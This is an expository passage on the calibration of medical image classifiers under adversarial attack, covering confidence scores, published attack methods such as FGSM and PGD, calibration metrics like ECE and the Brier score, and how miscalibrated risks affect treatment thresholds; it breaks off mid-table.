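# Calibration of health classifiers under adversarial attack

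## Health classifiers, their confidence scores and adversarial attacks

A health classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a chest radiograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) or "no finding". It also gives a probability that the class is correct, which clinicians can use. For example, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a diagnostic system that hands a case over to a doctor when the probability is low. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the program is right.

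An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input that corrupts the output. In a medical image, the change is often too faint for a person to see. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalCErt* that most work on guaranteed protection against these attacks covers only the predicted class, although an attack can also distort the probability.

### From a radiograph to a confidence score

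Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built a typical classifier for pneumothorax. They took a neural network that others had trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on public chest radiographs with known labels. Such a network receives a radiograph as a list of numbers. For a very similar model, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which gives a list of 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw output, called a logit, for each class.

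Raw outputs can be any size, positive or negative. Suppose that for one patient they are 2.0 for pneumothorax and 0.6 for no finding. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw output for class $k$, and the denominator sums over all classes. Since $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{0.6}$ about 1.82, pneumothorax gets 7.39 / 9.21, or 80%, and no finding gets the remaining 20%. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here pneumothorax, and the confidence is that probability, 80%.

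Now take another patient whose raw outputs are reversed. The predicted class is "no finding" and the confidence is again 80%, but the predicted risk, the probability of the disease itself, is 20%. Doctors mostly think in terms of risk, while papers on attacks mostly report confidence. In a two-class task, one is easily converted into the other, but they are also easily confused, because a very high confidence can go with a very low risk. Confidence never drops below 50% in a two-class task, but it can fall almost to 25% with four classes, as in a model Ma and colleagues trained that could also predict "mass" and "nodule".

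Clinical software often applies a cutoff to a model's score instead of choosing the most probable class. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) note in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that most two-class models produce a continuous score, which a cutoff converts into yes or no, and that the choice of cutoff often depends on practical concerns outside the technology. A hospital worried about missed cases might flag every patient with a predicted risk above 15%, including a patient at 20%, for whom "no finding" is by far the more likely class. If an attacker lowered that patient's predicted risk to 10%, the flag would disappear, but the most probable class would stay the same.

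Health classifiers also take inputs other than chest radiographs. Finlayson and colleagues also built classifiers for diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and for melanoma from magnified photographs of the skin. Fillioux and colleagues use eleven sets of medical images, including pathology, blood and tissue images. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) classify heart rhythms from one-channel and twelve-channel electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity over time. Patient records and clinical text can serve as inputs too. All these classifiers convert raw outputs into probabilities in much the same way.

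### Accuracy and calibration can fail separately

Softmax ensures that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, but they may not match how often the predictions are right. Guo and colleagues explain that if a model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8 should be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident.

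Making a classifier more accurate does not automatically make its confidence scores more reliable, or vice versa. For example, two classifiers might read the same 100 radiographs. Classifier A gets 90 right but reports 99% confidence in every answer, so a doctor who believed its scores would expect one error and get ten. Classifier B gets only 70 right but reports 70% confidence in every answer, so the doctor would expect the 30 errors it makes. Both classifiers need improvement, A in its confidence scores and B in its diagnoses.

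Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network of an older design with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. They offer a plausible explanation but do not claim to have proved it. Training rewards a network for assigning a high probability to the correct label. Once a large network gets nearly all of its training examples right, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them, and it carries that confidence over to new images, which it gets right less often.

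Accuracy can hide missed diagnoses in medicine, where disease is usually the rarer class. Kulkarni and colleagues work through a test on 100 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. The classifier is right about 85 of the 100 but finds only 5 of the 10 sick patients.

### What an attacker may change, and by how much

An adversarial perturbation is a list of small numbers $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the input $x$, so that the classifier receives $x + \delta$ in place of $x$. Without a limit the exercise would be trivial, since the attacker could simply replace a healthy patient's radiograph with a sick patient's. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, and allow only perturbations whose size stays within it. Two measures of size, or norms, are common:

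- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 1/255 lets the attacker alter every value in the image, but none by more than 1/255. If values run from 0 to 1, that is one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, in other words ordinary distance. The attacker can spread this budget thinly over the image or spend it in one place.

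The same budget allows very different changes under the two norms. Fillioux and colleagues use an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1. On a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, an attacker could use all of it to change one value by about 25 grey levels, or spread it evenly and change each value by less than a tenth of a level. Changing every value by one full level takes an $\ell_2$ budget of about 1.5. Readers therefore need to know the norm and the scale of the data to interpret a claim that a model withstands attack "at 0.1".

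*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such faint changes can have an effect. Suppose a raw output were the sum of all 150,528 input values, each multiplied by a weight. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by 1/255, and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount, raises the sum by about 590 times the average size of a weight, because all the small changes push it in the same direction. The two raw outputs for the radiograph above were only 1.4 apart. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same thing to happen.

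A perturbation with a small norm can still produce an implausible input. Wiedeman and Wang recount that when other researchers applied the standard attack to ECGs, it left square-edged artefacts that no heart would produce, and they had to smooth the perturbation to make it plausible. Norms that measure changes in pixel brightness hardly apply to records and text. Finlayson and colleagues describe an attacker who picks billing codes or words that are each truthful but together mislead a payment algorithm.

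### How an attack finds its perturbation

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal weights, and can compute exactly how each input value affects the output. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks that access but can, for instance, send the model many queries and observe the answers. The attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model, because attacks often transfer between models. Finlayson and colleagues trained a second model with the same design, attacked it, and fed the resulting images to the original.

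Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The loss $L$ grows as the model (with weights $\theta$) puts less probability on the true class $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each input value would increase or reduce the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full budget, in one step, in the direction that increases the loss.

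Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is projection, which moves the input back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes it outside the budget around the original image. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can change direction along the way, while FGSM moves in a straight line. On Ma and colleagues' chest radiographs, PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM at very small budgets. Their undefended model classified 93.99% of clean images correctly. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3/255, accuracy fell to 16.26% under FGSM and 0.56% under PGD. At 1/255, it was 1.90% under FGSM and 0%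 under PGD.

Finlayson and colleagues also recorded their model's confidence. On clean radiographs, its accuracy was 94.9% and its average confidence was 96.1%, a gap of about one percentage point. Under white-box PGD, accuracy fell to 0% while average confidence rose to 100.0%. Under black-box PGD, accuracy was 15.1% and average confidence was 92.6%. The white-box confidence is partly a product of the attack itself. In a two-class task, PGD keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the prediction has flipped, which raises the probability of the wrong class by the same amount. The black-box confidence is harder to explain this way. Under either attack, a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed most of the errors.

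### Attacks on the label and attacks on the confidence

FGSM and PGD in these forms are label attacks because they aim to change the predicted class. They also disturb the confidence, but as a side effect. A calibration attack aims to change the confidence while leaving the predicted class as it was. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) built such attacks from the same methods, but kept a step only if the predicted class had not changed.

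For the radiograph with 80% on pneumothorax, an underconfidence attack would lower the probability towards 50%, and an overconfidence attack would raise it towards 100%. The prediction would remain "pneumothorax" in both cases. Obadinma and colleagues also describe a more damaging combination, which raises the confidence of wrong predictions and lowers that of right ones. To do this, the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. Another variant draws a target confidence at random for each input, producing scores that look more ordinary but mean very little. The researchers ran their experiments on everyday photographs and traffic signs, not on patient data.

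A calibration attack leaves accuracy unchanged, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have no sign of it. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that a label attack harms calibration as well as accuracy, since it changes both how often the model is right and how confident it is.

### Defended models

A defended model is a classifier that its developers have trained or modified to resist adversarial attacks. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, report that the most studied defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels. Other defences clean the input before classification. This is risky for medical images because cleaning can remove signs of disease, which may cover only a few pixels. Others add a detector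 that tries to recognise attacked inputs but does not diagnose them.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy can be modest even for a good defence. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks, which was a considerable achievement at the time. Robust accuracy also does not measure confidence. A model that is right on 46% of attacked images would get the same score whether its confidence on them was 46% or 95%.

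Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM examples, which reduced its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the attacked digits it still got wrong was 81.4%, which they called unfortunate. Because this figure covers only the errors, it doesn't show whether the network was overconfident overall. A model that gave every attacked digit 82% confidence and got 82% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, and its errors would also carry 82% confidence. Distinguishing that model from an overconfident one requires comparing confidence with accuracy over all the attacked inputs. Clinicians need to know whether they can believe a classifier's confidence on attacked inputs after a defence.

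## What calibration under attack means and how it is measured

If a classifier is calibrated, its confidence matches its accuracy at every level $t$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = t) = t$$

This is top-label calibration, so named because it covers only the class that the model ranks first. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* measures calibration in this sense and describes the choice as common practice. Medical researchers more often check the predicted risk. Of the patients with a predicted risk $r$ of some disease, a share $r$ should have it:

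$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{predicted risk} = r) = r$$

A classifier can have perfect top-label calibration and still give badly wrong risks. Suppose it classifies 1,000 patients for one disease, always with 90% confidence. It labels 100 patients "disease", 50 of them correctly, and the other 900 "no disease", 850 of them correctly. In total, 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct, which matches the 90% confidence. But the predicted risk was 90% in the "disease" group, where only 50% are ill, and 10% in the "no disease" group, where 5.6% are ill. The classifier overstates the risk in both groups, and the errors cancel only because top-label calibration pools the two labels.

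With more than two classes, top-label calibration also leaves out the probabilities of all classes except the one ranked most likely. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* that this matters in diagnosis, where a doctor may want a reliable probability for an unlikely disease.

Researchers use "weak" and "strong" calibration in two different ways. Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023), in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework*, call top-label calibration weak, and call a model strongly calibrated if its probabilities are right for all classes at once. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four levels for predicted risk. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the share of patients with the disease. Weak calibration also requires that the risks are, on average,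 neither too extreme nor too moderate. Moderate calibration is the condition on predicted risk given above. Strong calibration requires the right risk for every possible combination of patient data, which they regard as utopian. Strong calibration would cover attacked images, since each is one such combination, but moderate calibration doesn't because it averages over all patients who share a score.

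### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Exact scores rarely repeat, so researchers usually sort predictions into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.9 and 1.0. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

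Medical calibration plots look the same but have predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of ill patients on the vertical axis. In these plots, a point above the diagonal means that the model underestimated the risk. At the low end of the scale, that is also overconfidence: if 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% are ill, the model gave "no disease" a probability of 90%, but only 80% of those patients were free of the disease.

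Panchenko (2021), in *Calibration of Classifiers*, warns that the plain diagram gives every bin the same visual weight, however few predictions it holds, and adds a histogram of the confidences. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that the plot also depends on how the predictions are grouped, and that a smoothed curve can be used instead. They still consider the plot, with confidence intervals, the key tool for assessing calibration. A model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others, which a single summary number does not show.

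The most common summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\Big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\Big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the number of all predictions, acc is the share of the bin that is right and conf is its average confidence. The usual version divides the scale into bins of equal width. If most confidences lie above 0.9, one or two bins then hold nearly all the predictions and the rest hold too few for a stable accuracy. Equal-count ECE, also called adaptive ECE, sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions, and the formula becomes a plain average:

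$$\text{ECE}_{\text{equal-count}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\Big|$$

However, a bin may cover a wide range of scores where predictions are sparse. Both versions also work for predicted risk if the share of ill patients replaces accuracy and the average risk replaces confidence. For the 1,000 patients above, the ECE is 0 for confidence and 0.08 for risk.

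### Clean, attacked and mixed inputs

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular population of inputs, and three populations matter for a defended classifier. Clean inputs are patient data that nobody has tampered with. Attacked inputs are the same data after a stated attack with a stated budget, and a different attack produces a different population with its own calibration error. The third population is the mixture a hospital would receive, which is mostly clean data with an unknown share of attacked data.

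An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. A classifier gives every image a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.75. It classifies 1,000 images, first clean and then attacked.

| Images | Confidence | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 700 | 665 | 0.95 |
| Clean | 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 |
| Attacked | 0.95 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| Attacked | 0.75 | 600 | 330 | 0.55 |

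On the clean images both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0. On the attacked images accuracy is 0.20 below confidence in both groups, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.20. In a reliability diagram the clean points lie on the diagonal and the attacked points lie 0.20 below it. The attack lowered average confidence from 0.89 to 0.83, but accuracy fell further, from 0.89 to 0.63.

Relabeling the scores, so that the classifier reports 0.75 in place of 0.95 and 0.55 in place of 0.75, lowers the ECE on the attacked images to 0 but raises it on the clean images from 0 to 0.20. The classifier is still right on 95% of the clean images that now get a score of 0.75, and on 75% of those that now get 0.55.

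No other relabelling works for both sets. A score of 0.95 has to become 0.95 for the clean images and 0.75 for the attacked ones, and a function of the score alone can return only one value. Giving every image the same confidence doesn't work either, because that value would have to be 0.89 for the clean set and 0.63 for the attacked set. Compromises leave some error on both sets. Moving both scores halfway between their clean and attacked values, to 0.85 and 0.65, leaves an ECE of 0.10 on each set. Keeping the 0.95 score and lowering the 0.75 score to 0.55 leaves 0.06 on the clean images and 0.08 on the attacked ones. Getting both to zero requires information beyond the score that separates attacked images from clean ones, so that each set can have its own relabelling.

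Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a similar conflict in real models, though they tested ordinary image corruption rather than attacks. They recalibrated recent image classifiers with several methods, including temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by one fitted number. Temperature scaling reduced one model's ECE on clean photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised the ECE of another model, EVA, on heavily corrupted photographs, by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest. The recent models had been underconfident on clean images. Corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, so this underconfidence had partly offset its effect until recalibration on clean data removed it.

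Suppose that 1% of a hospital's images are attacked, and that the classifier from the table reads 100,000 of the hospital's images with its original scores. About 69,700 images get a confidence of 0.95, and 94.9% of those predictions are right. The other 30,300 get 0.75, and 74.6% are right. The ECE across all the images is 0.002, and even in a sample this large the two gaps are barely bigger than chance variation, so an audit of the hospital's overall calibration would find nothing wrong. Yet 370 of the 1,000 patients with attacked images get a wrong diagnosis, compared with the 170 implied by the scores.

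Researchers can produce the same illusion by pooling their test data. If a study combined the 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and recalibrated on the whole set, the scores would become about 0.88 and 0.62. The pooled ECE would be 0, but the clean images alone would have an ECE of 0.09 from underconfidence, and the attacked images alone would have an ECE of 0.09 from overconfidence. A study that reports calibration for a mixture therefore also needs to report the share of attacked inputs and separate figures for the clean and attacked parts.

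### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. For confidence, with $z_n$ the confidence of prediction $n$ and $c_n$ equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (z_n - c_n)^2$$

The version for predicted risk replaces $z_n$ with the risk and $c_n$ with whether the patient has the disease. In a two-class task, both versions give the same score. A third version sums the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the score in a two-class task, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

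In the attacked group with a confidence of 0.95, three quarters of the predictions are right and each contributes 0.05², or 0.0025. The remaining quarter are wrong and each contributes 0.95², or 0.9025. The group's average is therefore 0.2275. Repeating this for every group gives a Brier score of 0.0895 for the clean images and 0.2635 for the attacked ones.

The score splits into two parts. If the groups $g$ each contain $n_g$ predictions with the same confidence $z_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, then

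$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(z_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,a_g(1-a_g)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The refinement part remains even when confidence matches accuracy exactly, and it is small only if the model can sort its predictions into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. From the clean images to the attacked ones, the calibration part rose from 0 to 0.04 and the refinement part from 0.0895 to 0.2235, so the attack raised the Brier score by 0.174. Recalibration, which relabels the scores, could remove the 0.04 due to miscalibration but not the other 0.134, which reflects lost diagnostic information.

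Van Calster and colleagues recommend measures that are "proper", meaning that no incorrect probabilities can have a better expected score than the correct ones. The Brier score is proper, but its size depends on how common the disease is. If a model gives every patient the average risk, its Brier score is 0.25 when half the patients are ill and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. A scaled version divides a model's Brier score by the score of that uninformative model and subtracts the result from 1, giving 0 for the uninformative model and 1 for a perfect one.

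### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov error

Gupta and colleagues avoid bins by comparing running totals. They sort the predictions from the lowest score to the highest and keep two sums, one of the correct answers and one of the confidences, each divided by $N$:

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + \frac{c_i}{N}, \qquad \tilde h_i = \tilde h_{i-1} + \frac{z_i}{N}, \qquad \text{KS} = \max_i |h_i - \tilde h_i|$$

In a calibrated model the two sums stay close together. For the attacked images they are 0.12 apart after the 600 predictions at 0.75, and 0.20 apart at the end. The largest gap, 0.20, is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) error, and here it equals the ECE. Gupta and colleagues show that the two measures agree whenever a model is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident. They differ when a model is underconfident at some scores and overconfident at others. If the lower-scoring half of the predictions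 were underconfident by 0.10 and the upper half overconfident by 0.10, the ECE would be 0.10, but the sums would drift 0.05 apart and then come back together, so the KS error would be 0.05.

### The intercept and slope used in medicine

Medical statisticians often fit a regression of the actual outcome on the predicted risk $\hat p$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{disease}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\hat p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

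Ideally, the intercept $\alpha$ is 0 and the slope $\beta$ is 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of about 80%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 20%. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high overall.

The intercept can be estimated in two ways. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues fix the slope at 1, so that the intercept measures only whether risks are too high or too low on average. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates the intercept and slope together. The resulting intercepts can differ widely. The same regression can be used for confidence, with a correct answer as the outcome. For the attacked images in the table, it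 gives an intercept of −1.18 with the slope fixed at 1, and an intercept of −0.33 and a slope of 0.49 when both are estimated together.

Either the slope or the overall level can be wrong while the other is right. The 2024 guidance tests a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. The slope was 0.93, so the spread of the estimated risks was about right. But there were 1.23 times as many cancers as the model predicted (95% interval 1.17 to 1.29).

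Nobody had attacked that model. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues gives another example, a model for obstructed coronary arteries developed at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. A defended classifier could be similarly miscalibrated at a new hospital. If testers compared its calibration on attacked images there with its calibration on clean images from the development centres, they would blame the attack for errors caused by the change of hospital. Using the same patients for both measurements avoids this.

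According to the 2019 paper, an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a calibration curve close to the diagonal. The paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise curve, and describes reporting only the intercept and slope as defensible for small datasets. If a disease affects 5% of patients, a test set needs about 4,000 patients to include 200 with the disease, which is more than many test sets hold.

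### Weaknesses of the expected calibration error

Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin covering confidences from 0.6 to 0.8 contains 100 predictions at 0.65, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 0.75, of which 65 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in each group and the more confident predictions are right less often. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but they hold fewer predictions, so each accuracy estimate is less certain.

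That uncertainty pushes ECE upwards because chance gaps in either direction count as error. For a perfectly calibrated source like the clean images above, ECE would average about 0.01 in random samples of 1,000 images and about 0.03 in samples of 100. A small set of attacked images can therefore appear miscalibrated by chance.

This explains an apparent conflict in the literature. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes the error from a fixed set of bins as a lower bound on the true calibration error, while *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes binned ECE as biased upwards. With unlimited data, only the cancellation inside bins remains, so ECE is too low. With the few thousand predictions of a typical test set, chance gaps often outweigh the cancellation, making ECE too high. *Classifier Calibration at Scale*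 (2026) notes that the bias depends strongly on the number of bins, and the 2025 work adds that no default number is best in every setting.

More refined bins do not fully solve the problem. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) restate a proof that no method can accurately estimate the true calibration error for every model and population, however much data it has. Nearly every score occurs only once, so accuracy could in principle jump up and down between neighbouring scores without any sample revealing it. Estimation becomes possible if accuracy changes fairly smoothly with the score, which they consider a mild assumption for standard classifiers.

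Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the predictions by score and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (y_i - z_i)(y_{i+1} - z_{i+1})$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th lowest score and $y_i$ is its outcome, 1 or 0. Squaring a single error would mix miscalibration with luck, since even a perfect 75% prediction is off by either 0.25 or 0.75. The luck of two different patients is independent, so it averages out of the product, leaving roughly the squared gap. The attacked images have a gap of 0.20 throughout, so their rankECE would be about 0.04, the same as the calibration part of their Brier score. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error. With 1,000 predictions, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.10 of its average with 95% probability, although the typical error in this example would be nearer 0.01.

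Berta and colleagues instead fit a recalibration function on part of the test data and measure on the rest how far it moves the scores in the right direction. If the scores were already calibrated, no function could improve them, so any reliable improvement is evidence of miscalibration. A poorly fitted function produces less improvement, so the estimate is too low on average, never too high. To test the method, they needed classifiers whose true calibration error was known. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers and drew new outcomes from a fitted model, which served as the truth. Most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data, including binned ECE, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials. The versions of their method, V-ECE, did so in 13% to 34%.

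An estimate that tends to be too low can help show that a defence leaves confidence unreliable, but it is less useful for showing that the remaining error is small. Many of the classifiers in this benchmark were also already well calibrated, and neither Berta and colleagues nor Chatterjee and Barber tested their measures on attacked inputs. However, V-ECE can split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which is useful for a defended model because it may have one on attacked images and the other on clean ones.

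Famiglini and colleagues also separate the two directions, using five Estimated Calibration Indices (ECI), including one for a chosen part of the scale, such as the region around a treatment threshold. A value of 1 means perfect calibration on these indices, but the 2024 medical guidance uses the same name and abbreviation for an average squared gap, for which 0 is perfect.

Even with these changes, calibration measures keep their most basic limit. Gupta and colleagues and Panchenko both observe that a model can ignore its input, report how common each class is, and be perfectly calibrated. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program that gives everyone a risk of 10% has an ECE of 0 but is no help in diagnosis. A defended classifier can drift towards this behaviour under attack. If the classifier in the table reported 0.63 for every attacked image, its ECE there would drop from 0.20 to 0.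 Its Brier score would also improve, from 0.2635 to 0.2331, though relabelling the two scores would lower it further, to 0.2235. But the hospital could no longer tell the safer predictions from the riskier ones. A measure of ranking can detect this failure. One such measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5, or chance level, when everyone has the same score.

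### What a study should state

Calibration error under attack is hard to interpret unless the attack is described. *Towards Certification* reports results for an adversarially trained model for everyday photographs, whose equal-count ECE was 9.03% on clean images. An attack that lowered the model's confidence without changing any predicted label raised the error to 13.54%. An attack that raised its confidence, with the same budget of 2/255, reduced the error to 0.91%, which implies that the model had been underconfident. Running only the second attack would therefore suggest that attacks improve calibration. Researchers should report the attack and its aim, what the attacker knows about the model, the norm and the budget. If they report results on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, they should also give the share that was attacked.

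Studies should report accuracy with every calibration figure, separately for clean and attacked inputs. A reliability diagram with a histogram shows where on the scale the calibration errors lie and how many patients they affect. Any ECE should come with the number of bins and the rule for placing them. *h-calibration* (2025) reports equal-width and equal-count versions side by side, which at least shows whether the result depends on that rule. The Brier score adds a measure that does not use bins. For a disease, studies should report the calibration of predicted risk as well as of confidence, with an intercept and slope and the convention used for the intercept. *TRIAGE*, a reporting framework for clinical prediction models, asks authors to name every measure and plot they use and to give their reasons. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025),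 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, also asks for a measure of clinical usefulness.

Confidence intervals for calibration are easy to leave out. Ocak and Çatak (2026), in *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, classify bone lesions on 3,746 radiographs. They report a Brier score and a 15-bin ECE, and warn that ECE is sensitive to the number of bins and to rare classes. In their methods, they list bootstrap confidence intervals for accuracy and three other classification measures, but not for either calibration measure. Bootstrapping, which means recomputing a result on many random resamples of the data, also works for calibration. In an attack study, each resample should keep the clean and attacked versions of a patient's image together, so that the interval also covers the change between them. A bootstrap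 interval does not correct the upward bias of ECE, so small test sets still need one of the newer estimators or a comparison with the ECE that chance alone would produce. Researchers should also show that the attack changed the model's outputs, since a failed attack leaves the inputs effectively clean, and a good calibration score on those is no evidence of a good defence.

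## Why clinical decisions depend on calibrated probabilities

A doctor who receives a predicted risk has to decide whether to act on it, for example by starting a treatment or ordering a scan. The decision depends on how likely the disease is and on what the patient stands to gain or lose. A 10% risk could justify a cheap and safe drug, but not major surgery.

### The treatment threshold

Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $C$ the harm of treating one who does not, measured in the same units and relative to no treatment. If the patient's risk is $p$, treatment brings an average benefit of $pB$ and an average harm of $(1-p)C$. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

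$$pB > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold, $t$. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. The same reasoning works for a diagnostic test, with the test's benefits and harms in place of the treatment's.

In a two-class task, the predicted class changes at a risk of 50%, which is the right threshold only if $B$ and $C$ are equal. Doctors act at far lower risks when a missed disease could kill, as with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Eggleton, Ryan and Gallego (2026), in *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, cite two studies in which only 4.3% and 2.7% of the CT scans ordered for suspected dissection showed one. A calibrated classifier would label nearly all of those patients "no dissection", so the label would be little help in deciding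 whom to scan.

Suppose the treatment threshold is 10% and an attack lowers a patient's predicted risk from 15% to 8%. The label stays "no disease", but the doctor no longer treats the patient. If this happens to 100 patients whose correct risk is 15%, 15 sick patients each lose a benefit worth nine times the harm of unnecessary treatment, while 85 well patients each avoid that harm. The net loss is 135 − 85 = 50 harms, equivalent to withholding treatment from between five and six sick patients.

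Reversing this decision also takes a smaller perturbation than changing the label. In a two-class model, the gap between the two raw outputs is the logit of the risk, which is −1.73 at a risk of 15%, −2.20 at 10% and 0 at 50%. The attacker therefore has to move the gap by 0.46 to reverse the decision (from 15% to 10%) and by 1.73 to change the label (from 15% to 50%). If the network responds roughly in proportion to the perturbation, reversing the decision takes about a quarter of the perturbation needed to change the label.

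Some larger errors do no harm at this threshold. An attack that lowers a patient's predicted risk from 60% to 40% changes the label and creates a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 7 in the example above, but the doctor treats the patient either way. ECE gives the larger gap more weight because it doesn't depend on the treatment threshold.

### Risks that depend on several diagnoses

With more than two classes, an attacker can reverse a decision without changing even the classifier's confidence. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes an invented patient with chest discomfort. For each possible cause, it gives the classifier's probability and the 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest among patients with that condition.

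| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk |
|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% |

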